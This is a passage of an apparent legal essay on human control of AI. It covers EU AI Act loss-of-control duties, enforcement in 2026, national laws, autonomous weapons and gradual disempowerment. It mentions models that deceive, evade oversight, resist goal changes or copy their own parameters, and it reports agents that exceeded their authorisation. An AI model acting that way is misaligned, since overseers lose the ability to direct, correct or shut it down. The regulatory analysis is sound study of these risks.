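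Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four additional duties:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that arise from developing the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
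- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties fall on the company that provides the model, not on the software house that builds a recruitment agent with it or the supermarket chain that uses the agent. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on grounds other than the threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office has confirmed that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. Providers cannot avoid the duties by releasing a model under an open licence, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

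Article 55 does not mention human oversight or control, but Recital 110 lists risks that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In other words, a model might do something other than what people intend, and people might be unable to correct it. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. It adds that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's life and depend partly on its autonomy and access to tools.

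The recital helps determine which risks Article 55 covers. The Commission similarly says that providers of the most advanced models must address loss of control, alongside risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, meant for providers of models with systemic risk, describes loss of control as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, evasion of human oversight and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

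Companies that sign this chapter must consider loss of control for every model with systemic risk. They decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, test the model, introduce safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they must reduce it before they go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. They must also protect the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, against theft and against attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere.

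The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 is binding, so a company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A company that has not signed could argue that its model poses no significant risk of loss of control, but recital 110 would make it hard to argue that the subject is irrelevant.

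| | Article 14 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whatever people use them for |
| Who must act | The system's provider, with matching duties for the deployer | The model's provider |
| Main duty | Make effective human oversight possible during use | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control |
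| Human role | Assigned people monitor the system and can override or stop it | The company evaluates the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| Start | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for products | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In 2026 several AI developers reported incidents in which agents exceeded their authorisation and affected outside organisations.

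The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

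On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to "get their advanced models under control". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

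The Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI more questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, still described investigations as a possible next step at that point, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had already called the Commission's inquiries an investigation in October.

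The November questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to back full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their models, because the strictest duties now depend on the companies' own declarations.

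Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models that companies are still testing, which could limit these powers considerably. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The official's position has the odd consequence that, for a model that has never been on the market, the rules on loss of control would start to apply only after the developer had lost control of it. One argument for applying them earlier is that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, but the Act generally excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. A court could reconcile the two provisions by applying Article 55 to the development of models that a company later releases, but that would still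 leave out models that the company only ever uses internally for research.

### Control as a principle or as a risk

The rules for models resemble a general requirement of human control in two ways that Article 14 does not. First, they apply to a powerful model whatever its use, whether companies use it to reject job applicants or to order milk. Second, loss of control, as the Code describes it, concerns people's ability to direct and shut down a model, which goes well beyond correcting a single decision. The legislators also mentioned control and human intent in recital 110, which suggests that they saw human control as more than a safeguard for individual applicants or borrowers.

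The Commission's power to take a model off the market goes further still, because it gives a public authority some influence over which models companies may offer, and so over how AI as a whole develops. But the Commission can use this power only to enforce the Act or to deal with serious systemic risks, so it cannot withdraw a safe model just because Europeans would prefer a different technological future.

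Article 55 nevertheless fits better with the view that the legislators treated loss of control as a risk to manage. It requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to ensure that a human can always stop the model. The Code lists loss of control alongside chemical weapons and cyberattacks as one of several ways a model could cause great harm. A company may proceed if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Under a principle of human primacy, keeping human authority over the model would matter in itself, even if losing it seemed unlikely to cause harm.

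Supporters of a wider principle could reply that a model does nothing until someone runs it as part of a system, so it makes sense to require human overseers for the system and risk management for the model, with both duties serving the same purpose. This reasonably explains why Article 55 does not mention overseers, but not why most systems need none. If the chain's milk-ordering agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider must deal with loss of control, but the chain does not have to assign anyone to watch the agent. If the agent runs on a smaller model, neither duty applies.

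The legislators may have placed duties where they expected the most serious harm, which would help explain the gap. The reported enforcement measures are consistent with this, since the Commission has mainly asked about testing, security, monitoring and incidents. Its question about models that are becoming harder to monitor comes closest to the concern behind Article 14, because nobody can reliably stop a system in time without knowing what it is doing.

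Even if providers fully complied with the Code and every AI model still shut down on command, people could gradually lose influence over their economy and institutions. The Code would not count this as loss of control.

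## Laws and treaties that state human control in broader terms

The supermarket chain's milk-ordering agent may fall outside both Article 14 and the rules for powerful models, but other texts might still cover it. Italy and South Korea have their own AI laws, the Council of Europe has drafted a treaty, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has adopted a recommendation. Governments have also argued for more than a decade about human control over weapons, which the AI Act does not cover.

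Several of these texts apply to more AI systems than Article 14 or describe the human role in stronger terms. They support the case for Article 14 as a legislative model if their drafters took the idea from it, because the article is then already serving as one. If the drafters instead worked from an older text that also influenced the AI Act, the resemblance shows that older text's influence. If they reached the idea independently, the texts are not evidence of Article 14's influence, but they may help a lawyer prove a general principle of EU law, as international instruments did in *Mangold*.

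### Italy's general principle

Among binding national texts, Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 comes closest to a general requirement of human control. Article 3(3) requires developers and users of AI to respect human autonomy and people's power to decide, and to ensure human oversight and intervention (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). Article 3 has no high-risk list, so the principle appears to cover the chain's sales forecasts as well as its recruitment tool.

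The article's scope is a little uncertain because it refers to AI "systems and models" followed by the words "for general purposes". The legal scholar Anrò (2026), in *I principi generali della legge italiana sull'IA*, applies "for general purposes" to both nouns, which would presumably exclude software built for a single task. But paragraph 5 mentions AI systems and general-purpose models separately, which supports the wider reading.

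Paragraph 5 also removes most of the principle's legal effect by providing that the law creates no new obligations beyond those in the AI Act. An Italian authority therefore could not fine the chain for leaving its milk orders without human oversight. The European Parliament's proposed Article 4a, which the EU legislators left out of the Act, had a similar limit that made its legal effect doubtful. Italy has in effect enacted much the same principle with much the same limit.

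Anrò still gives the principles some weight, describing them as ethical ones that become, or aspire to become, legal standards for judging the conduct of public bodies and companies. An Italian judge might use them to interpret an unclear duty in another law. But Anrò also calls Article 3 programmatic, and it is hard to see how a company could break a principle that adds nothing to its existing obligations.

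She considers paragraph 5 unnecessary in any case, because the AI Act is an EU regulation with uniform rules that leave national parliaments little room to add their own. The Commission took a similar position when it examined the Italian bill in November 2024. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, it asked Italy to remove restrictions on the use of non-high-risk AI in the learned professions. The Act may therefore prevent member states from extending Article 14 one by one.

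Article 3 and the AI Act appear to draw on a shared source. Anrò reports that the government's explanatory report traces the principles in Article 3(1) to the EU expert group whose 2019 guidelines are also cited in the AI Act's recitals. The wording of Article 3(3) also matches the group's principles on human autonomy, prevention of harm and human oversight. But it includes none of the specific powers in Article 14 of the AI Act, such as the power to reverse an output or stop a system.

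### Decisions that Italy reserves to people

Italy has more specific rules for particular decisions. Four are in Law 132, and a decree of October 2026 added one for employment.

| Field | What people must decide | Consequence of a breach in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Magistrates decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what measures to adopt | None |
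| Health care | AI supports prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but medical professionals always make the decision | None |
| Public administration | AI supports the work, and a person remains solely responsible for the decision | None |
| Learned professions | AI performs only supporting tasks, and the professional's own intellectual work must predominate | None |
| Employment | A person makes the final decision on hiring, changes to the job, discipline, performance assessments and dismissal | The decision is void |

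The rule for courts is the firmest of the four in Law 132. A judge may let software search case law or summarise evidence, but she must decide for herself whether a witness is credible. If she adopted the software's assessment instead, the losing party could presumably raise this on appeal. The rule mostly confirms Italy's constitution, which already provides that magistrates exercise the judicial function. It also resembles recital 61 of the AI Act more closely than it does Article 14. Under recital 61, AI may support judges, but a human must make the final decision.

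Despite the Commission's objection, Italy kept at least the substance of its rule for professions. The rule restricts AI to supporting tasks, and it covers all AI, not just high-risk AI. A lawyer who lets a chatbot write an entire contract therefore seems to break Article 13 of the Italian law, even though the AI Act would generally treat the chatbot as low-risk.

The employment rule, set out in Legislative Decree 179/2026 and in force since 23 October, has more serious consequences. According to Mondaq's *AI Act—Italy's Implementing Legislation*, the person who makes the final decision needs genuine and independent authority, and an employee's consent does not waive this requirement. Domani's *Decreto sull'Ai, ecco come funzioneranno i controlli su lavoro, scuola e professioni* (2026) adds that formal approval of the software's result should not be enough. A store manager who dismisses a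 cashier by confirming the software's recommendation after ten seconds would risk having the dismissal declared void.

However, the decree's human-decision rule does not cover the process that the chain most wants to automate, which is searching for and screening candidates, even when screening eliminates someone. If the chain recruited in Italy, the decree would not require its recruiter to consider the 1,600 applicants whose applications nobody reads. Those applicants could ask for an explanation, and a person would have to be involved in giving it. The GDPR might still require more, since a national decree cannot remove the protection of Article 22.

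Mondaq links the employment rule to Article 22 of the GDPR and to the Italian law's own article on work. The rule therefore comes from the tradition of reserving decisions for humans, which is older than Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act also expressly lets member states give workers more protection, so Italy had more freedom here than in regulating AI generally.

Criminal law provides the clearest evidence of Article 14's influence. Under Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, anyone who fails to adopt human oversight measures for a high-risk system can go to prison for one to five years if the failure endangers life or safety. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a range of two to eight years if it endangers the security of the state. Those who design, produce or sell such systems are liable if they are grossly negligent, while professional users are liable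 only if they omit oversight intentionally.

Italy's offence borrows the concepts of high-risk AI and human oversight from the AI Act, but it enforces the oversight duty only within the same high-risk category. It does not cover the milk-ordering agent, and it would rarely cover the recruitment tool, because an unfair ranking seldom endangers anyone's life. A hospital that let software decide unsupervised which emergency patients to treat first would be a more likely defendant. Even the hospital might argue that it had no duty to take oversight measures before Article 14 applies.

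### South Korea's rule for high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, nearly two years before Article 14 applies to recruitment tools. Companies it covers must ensure "human management and supervision" of high-impact AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes this as a mechanism for human intervention and supervision.

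High-impact AI is also a limited category. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), in the English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as AI in certain areas that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights. The areas include drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, student assessment, and decisions on jobs and loans. The category could include a tool that ranks job applicants but would exclude software that forecasts milk sales.

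The duty falls on businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. This clearly includes the software company that sells the ranking tool, but it may not include an employer that only ranks its own applicants, because the employer does not offer the ranking to anyone. The AI Act avoids this problem by giving deployers separate duties.

The Korean provision is also much shorter than Article 14. The Korean Act does not list what the supervisor must be able to do, so a company has to look for details in secondary rules and in the science ministry's guidelines. Digital Policy Alert records that the ministry issued these guidelines on the day the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily reported that a draft decree of November 2025 also required companies to publish their main supervision measures, except for trade secrets. Publication would let outsiders compare what different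 companies mean by supervision. The EU AI Act does not generally require companies to publish these measures.

The ministry can investigate breaches and order a company to correct its conduct. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about €20,000), compared with a maximum of at least €15 million in the EU. The government also planned a grace period before imposing fines. In *S. Korea*, Lee (2025) reported a backlash against the draft decree over its limited scope and delayed penalties.

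South Korea may have copied Article 14. Its parliament passed its AI law about seven months after the EU adopted the AI Act, and the two laws have a similar structure. Both list sensitive uses, then set duties on risk management, documentation and human supervision. The Future of Privacy Forum has compared the two laws.

There are also reasons to doubt that South Korea modelled its law on the EU's. *Korea's New AI Law*, from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, denies in its full title that the law is Brussels' progeny. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the ministry had already published national ethics guidelines for "human-centred AI" in 2020, the year before the Commission proposed Article 14. South Korea also set its threshold for the most powerful systems at 10²⁶ computing operations, which is ten times the EU's figure but matches the one in a 2023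 US executive order. Korean officials were therefore probably looking at more than one foreign precedent.

Some EU influence on the overall design seems likely. The evidence that the EU influenced the supervision clause is weaker, because a phrase as short as "human management and supervision" could have many sources. A statement by the drafters naming Article 14 as their source would confirm the link.

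### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. States outside Europe can also join. The convention covers activities throughout the life of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, while Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems.

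Articles 7 and 8 concern human control most directly. Article 7 requires states to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Article 8 requires them to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The official explanatory report links autonomy to people's control over the use and effects of AI in their lives, which is broader than control over one system.

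Oversight means something different in Article 8 than in Article 14 of the AI Act. The explanatory report mentions audits, certification, codes of practice and supervisory authorities. A state could therefore argue that it complied with Article 8 by giving a regulator power to inspect recruitment software, even if no recruiter could override the software's rankings. The report refers more clearly to human review when it explains Article 15, on safeguards for people whose rights an AI system significantly affects. These safeguards may include review by a person before or after the decision.

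Article 16(4) addresses control over the course of AI more directly than Article 14 does. It requires states to assess whether they need a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States must therefore consider whether society should use AI for a certain purpose at all, although they do not have to ban any use.

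The convention binds the states that join it and does not directly bind companies. States must apply its principles to public authorities and to private actors working for those authorities. States can either apply the convention's obligations to other companies or take other suitable measures. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. States report to a conference of the parties and try to settle disputes peacefully. The convention provides no fines or special court for states that fall short.

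The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign the convention, on 5 September 2024. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025, more than a dozen states had signed it and none had ratified it. The Council of Europe's treaty office lists any later ratifications online.

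The Commission negotiated the convention for the EU while the AI Act was still under discussion, and both texts base their definition of AI systems on the OECD's. The convention's oversight clause has little in common with the wording of Article 14, so shared sources and overlapping negotiators explain the similarities between the two texts better than copying does.

When the EU decided to sign the convention, it stated that it would implement it only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Ratification would therefore not by itself create a new oversight duty for the milk-ordering agent. It could still support the argument for a general requirement, because an international treaty on AI and human dignity is closer to the sources in *Mangold* than an expert group's guidelines are. But a lawyer would have to explain how a duty "tailored" to contexts and risks becomes one rule that a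 judge can apply everywhere.

### UNESCO on life-and-death decisions

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted by UNESCO's 193 member states in November 2021, uses stronger words than any of these laws. It states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and that people should make the final determination where a decision may be irreversible or concern life and death.

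The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and some seem unavoidable. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds. If a doctor had to approve each shock, the patient could die before the doctor responded. People can still decide who receives the device, test it and set its operating limits.

UNESCO's Recommendation allows this kind of delegation. People may cede control in limited contexts because a machine works better, as long as people make that choice. This resembles human-in-command. The Recommendation also states that a person or an existing legal entity must always be responsible, and that human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by individuals.

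UNESCO's Recommendation is addressed to governments and is not binding. UNESCO expects them to put it into practice and report on their progress, but it cannot fine a country that lets software make life-and-death decisions. A national court could cite the text as evidence of what states consider acceptable, but could not treat it as a treaty.

The Recommendation's basic idea cannot have come from Article 14, because UNESCO's experts had included human oversight in a draft of September 2020, seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. They may have known the EU's 2019 guidelines, so the two texts may not be wholly independent. The near-universal support for the Recommendation is useful evidence that governments find the idea attractive, though they can agree to a principle more easily when breaking it carries no penalty.

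### Meaningful human control of weapons

Life-and-death decisions are most contentious in war, which most of the binding texts do not cover. Italy's law excludes the armed forces' national defence activities, although those activities must respect fundamental rights. South Korea's Act excludes AI used only for defence or national security. The separate international talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in those functions. These weapons need not use AI. A remotely operated drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses each target.

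In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began to promote the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed exact definition, but it usually means that a commander must understand how a weapon selects targets and know enough about the place where it will be used. She must also be able to limit the targets, area and duration of the attack. Someone should be able to call off the attack where possible, and a person must be answerable for the result.

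The word "meaningful" is included because a human's presence alone is little evidence of control. Suppose a ship's defence system detects 30 incoming drones that will arrive within a minute. An officer who had to approve every shot would have two seconds per target and would probably approve them all. She would have more influence if she decided beforehand that the system may fire only at drones, only within five kilometres and only for the next hour. The recruitment agent raises the same problem of oversight, but here a wrong result can kill people who have no chance to complain.

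States disagree about which of these arrangements is enough. The strictest view requires a person to approve each attack, while a looser one accepts limits that a commander sets in advance. The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under that wording, a commander can exercise judgment when she deploys the weapon, even if she cannot control every later strike. A draft that circulated in the talks in 2025 called for human judgement and control appropriate to the context.

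Opponents of a new treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the laws of war, which already apply to these weapons, are sufficient. These laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replies that these rules are difficult to follow with a weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest.

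Enforcement would be difficult even with agreed wording. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A government could claim that an officer approved a strike, and outsiders might have no records to check the claim against. A country may also fear that waiting for human approval would make it lose to one that does not wait.

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and in 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them. Article 14 played no part in the origin of this debate. The debate may even have had some influence on Article 14, since the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines supported a 2018 European Parliament resolution that demanded meaningful human control over such weapons. The weapons talks are therefore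 the best example of independent convergence, but they concern the use of force, and the reasons for human control there do not carry over easily to everyday software, such as a program that orders milk.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's member states held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. An expert group had already reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but had not settled whether it would be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

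Many states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, puts the number at around 100 and lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so majority support was not enough.

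The compromise gives the expert group two more years, in which it must develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged its limitations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

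In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly does not need consensus, so supporters could try to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could write a strict definition of meaningful human control, but it would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

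## Reducing risk or keeping humans in charge

Governments may want a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon for different reasons. They may expect an officer to make fewer mistakes than a machine, want someone who can be held responsible for the deaths, or think that machines should have no authority over people's lives, however well they perform. The same three reasons can support Article 14. Which of them is right starts to matter once a machine oversees better than a person, because the first reason then no longer supports requiring a human.

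Suppose the supermarket chain tests two ways of checking 10,000 decisions by its ranking tool. After the recruiter's checks, 540 decisions are wrong, compared with 248 after checks by a second program. Whether the law should still require the recruiter's checks depends on why it required them.

### Fewer harms

If Article 14 exists only to reduce harm, the recruiter's role becomes hard to defend, even as an extra safeguard. If she rechecked the second program's work with her usual accuracy, wrong decisions would rise from 248 to about 369. Corrêa and colleagues accept that technology is better at oversight than people where a task involves far more information and requires far more accuracy than people can manage, as in monitoring electricity distribution.

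Safety is still a reason to keep a person who can halt everything. Two programs trained on similar data may miss the same errors, and 10,000 past decisions provide little evidence about a failure that occurs once in ten years. But this argument depends on evidence about how machines fail, and it could stop holding if machines improve enough.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) turn the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. They read Article 14 as requiring "meaningful human control" and leaving ultimate responsibility with human operators. This reading goes beyond the article, which mentions neither, but responsibility is a serious reason to want a human involved.

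Corrêa and colleagues argue that, so far, only humans can compensate victims and be deterred by the threat of liability. But a company can also pay compensation and be deterred by fines, so the law could hold the chain liable for a wrongful rejection without requiring a person to watch the software.

Even if the company pays the applicant, the applicant may not get an explanation from anyone who could have prevented the mistake. Baum and colleagues address this with what they call strict moral answerability. In their example, a research-group leader has an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If the agent wrongly declined a student's request, she would owe the student an explanation even if she had not been careless and had never read the message, because she had the opportunity to set the agent's rules beforehand.

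On this view, a better machine overseer changes the human's role but does not eliminate it. The chain's head of recruitment could be responsible for the second program if she chose it, set its limits and inspected its results. But she would need a real opportunity to take precautions. If nobody at the chain could understand or replace the program, naming her as responsible would only give the chain someone to blame.

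Corrêa and colleagues also argue that humans bring empathy to decisions. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that he is caring for his siblings. If empathy matters because it leads to better decisions, this is another version of the argument about harm, and a machine that asked the right questions might do as well. But if it matters that another person has understood the student's situation, no machine can replace the teacher. That is a good reason to involve people in some decisions, but it does not apply to uses of AI such as sales forecasting.

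### The words "natural persons"

Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee a high-risk system, and under Article 14(2) the purpose of that oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. If the chain relied on the second program alone for oversight, it would reduce the risk of wrong decisions but still break the rule. A court could hardly interpret "natural persons" to include software, so the rule would require a human even where a machine reduced risks better.

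Supporters of human primacy can cite this as evidence that legislators wanted human control as an end in itself. Corrêa and colleagues describe keeping humans involved, even where a machine could do the job, as "a normative and political choice". Legislators did choose to require oversight by "natural persons", but their reason cannot be inferred from those words.

The Act may require human oversight only because that was the best way to reduce risk when it was written. Safety laws often prescribe the best means available at the time, and "natural person" is the ordinary legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. A law that requires a lifeguard at every public pool does not mean that only humans may ever rescue swimmers, and legislators might change it if cameras and robots became better at the job. Article 14(2) fits this explanation better because it mentions risks but not human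 authority.

The wording and the purpose conflict less in practice than they seem to. The chain could let the second program check every decision and give the recruiter the power to overrule or stop the program. Article 14 generally requires her to have this power but not to use it often. If she stepped in only when something had clearly gone wrong, she would add far fewer errors than the 121 that resulted from rechecking everything.

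### Human primacy in the Oviedo Convention

Of the three justifications, only human primacy clearly requires a human overseer even when a machine would perform better. The principle covers both human interests and human authority, and a law can protect human interests without establishing human authority.

The Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in Oviedo in 1997, openly states a principle of this kind. Under Article 2, titled "Primacy of the human being", a person's interests and welfare "shall prevail over the sole interest of society or science". According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), this principle inspired the whole convention, and all its articles must be interpreted in light of it. The AI Act has no such article. If it did, a judge would have a strong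 reason to read Article 14 as more than a safety rule.

Even so, the convention does not make this priority absolute. The explanatory report calls it a priority "in principle", and Article 26 lets the general interest prevail in precisely defined situations.

Article 2 also differs in subject from a general requirement of human control, because it ranks the individual above science and society. This ranking matters most in medical research, where a doctor may not sacrifice a patient to gain knowledge that would help thousands of others. The Council of Europe's *The Oviedo Convention and human rights principles regarding health*, which discusses AI in medicine, likewise describes the principle as the primacy of the patient's interests. If a program diagnosed cancer more reliably than any doctor, those interests would be a reason to use it, perhaps without a doctor who could overrule it.

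In the convention, human authority comes from the rule on consent in Article 5. A patient can refuse treatment or withdraw consent at any time, even if refusing is medically unwise, and a better machine would not change that. But the patient has this authority over her own body. The recruiter decides about other people's applications, so she cannot claim that her own autonomy entitles her to overrule a more accurate program. Extending primacy to the recruiter requires a further argument, for example that people should have a say in how society makes important decisions about them.

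### A thousand employers and one model

That argument concerns society as a whole, but Article 14 applies to one system and one deployer at a time. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same screening model, and each receives 200 applications. Each has trained staff who can override any result and do so in 2% of cases. Outside remote biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a person to confirm every result, so all 1,000 employers may comply. Together they override 4,000 results, and the model determines the other 196,000, or 98%.

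Now suppose the model marks down applicants with long career breaks, and a woman who has had one applies to 20 of these employers. If 20 recruiters judged her independently and each had a 20% chance of inviting her, she would have about a 99% chance of at least one interview. If the model rejects her everywhere and each employer independently has only a 2% chance of overriding the rejection, her chance of at least one interview falls to 33%. Each employer can correct its own decision about her, but none of them can see how far her chances have fallen across all 20.

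The 98% figure probably overstates the model's influence, because recruiters may leave a result unchanged when they would have reached it themselves. Measuring that influence would require comparing the outcomes with the same recruiters' decisions without the model.

Humans also still have some control in the example, because the people at the company that provides the model can change the outcomes at all 1,000 employers with one update. Influence over the labour market has shifted from employers and applicants to a few people at the provider. Article 14 lets each employer override the model or stop using it, but it gives nobody control over the combined effect across employers.

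### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what could happen if this pattern spread through the economy, culture and government. It argues that institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

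If AI did most of the work, institutions would depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The paper compares such institutions to states funded by oil revenue, whose citizens have less influence because the state needs less tax from them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this process could lead society away from human interests even if every AI system did what its local goals specified, without rebelling or malfunctioning. They mention hiring as a decision that companies may increasingly delegate to AI. Competition encourages this, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to faster rivals.

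*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well. The recruiter and the screening model are such a team, and her 2% override rate may do little to change the qualities the team selects for in applicants.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people could keep formal control but have little influence. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between formal authority and effective influence. It treats a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

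*Gradual Disempowerment* includes mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among its remedies, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each limit on AI sacrifices some of its benefits, so companies have an incentive to evade it. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind those that do not. The paper therefore supports the aim of a general requirement more than it supports extending Article 14 to achieve it.

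### Critics of the scenario

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control. It predicts that many people will own AI and keep one another in check, and it finds no real argument that AI systems would collude against humanity. The point about collusion misses much of the scenario, in which the 1,000 employers never coordinate but produce a common result because they use the same model.

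The question about past control is harder to dismiss, because nobody controlled the labour market before AI either. But the shared model removes the differences in preference among 1,000 recruiters, which gave an applicant with an unusual career more than one chance.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the more damaging criticism that AI would probably give great power to a few owners and officials rather than disempower everyone. People would own the AI systems and receive their income, and governments could tax any systems that earned wages for themselves. For everyone to lose power, the systems would probably have to be misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their users had not intended. The post's guess is that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

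The screening model fits this criticism, since its provider gains the influence that others lose. But extreme concentration of power would also be a poor outcome for a principle meant to keep humans in charge. A law that required only that some human be in control of AI would permit such concentration.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could slow the decline. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Applicants whom the shared model rejected 20 times could sue or protest, and unions could demand its removal. The AI Act is evidence that institutions respond to such concerns before the worst happens.

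*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, replies to common objections. In his experience, critics shift the burden of protecting people from one institution to another. They say that the state will redistribute wealth if people lose economic power, and that culture and democracy will correct the state if it stops responding to citizens. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all these institutions have served people partly because they needed people. A citizen who lives on state payments becomes more dependent on a government that needs her taxes less.

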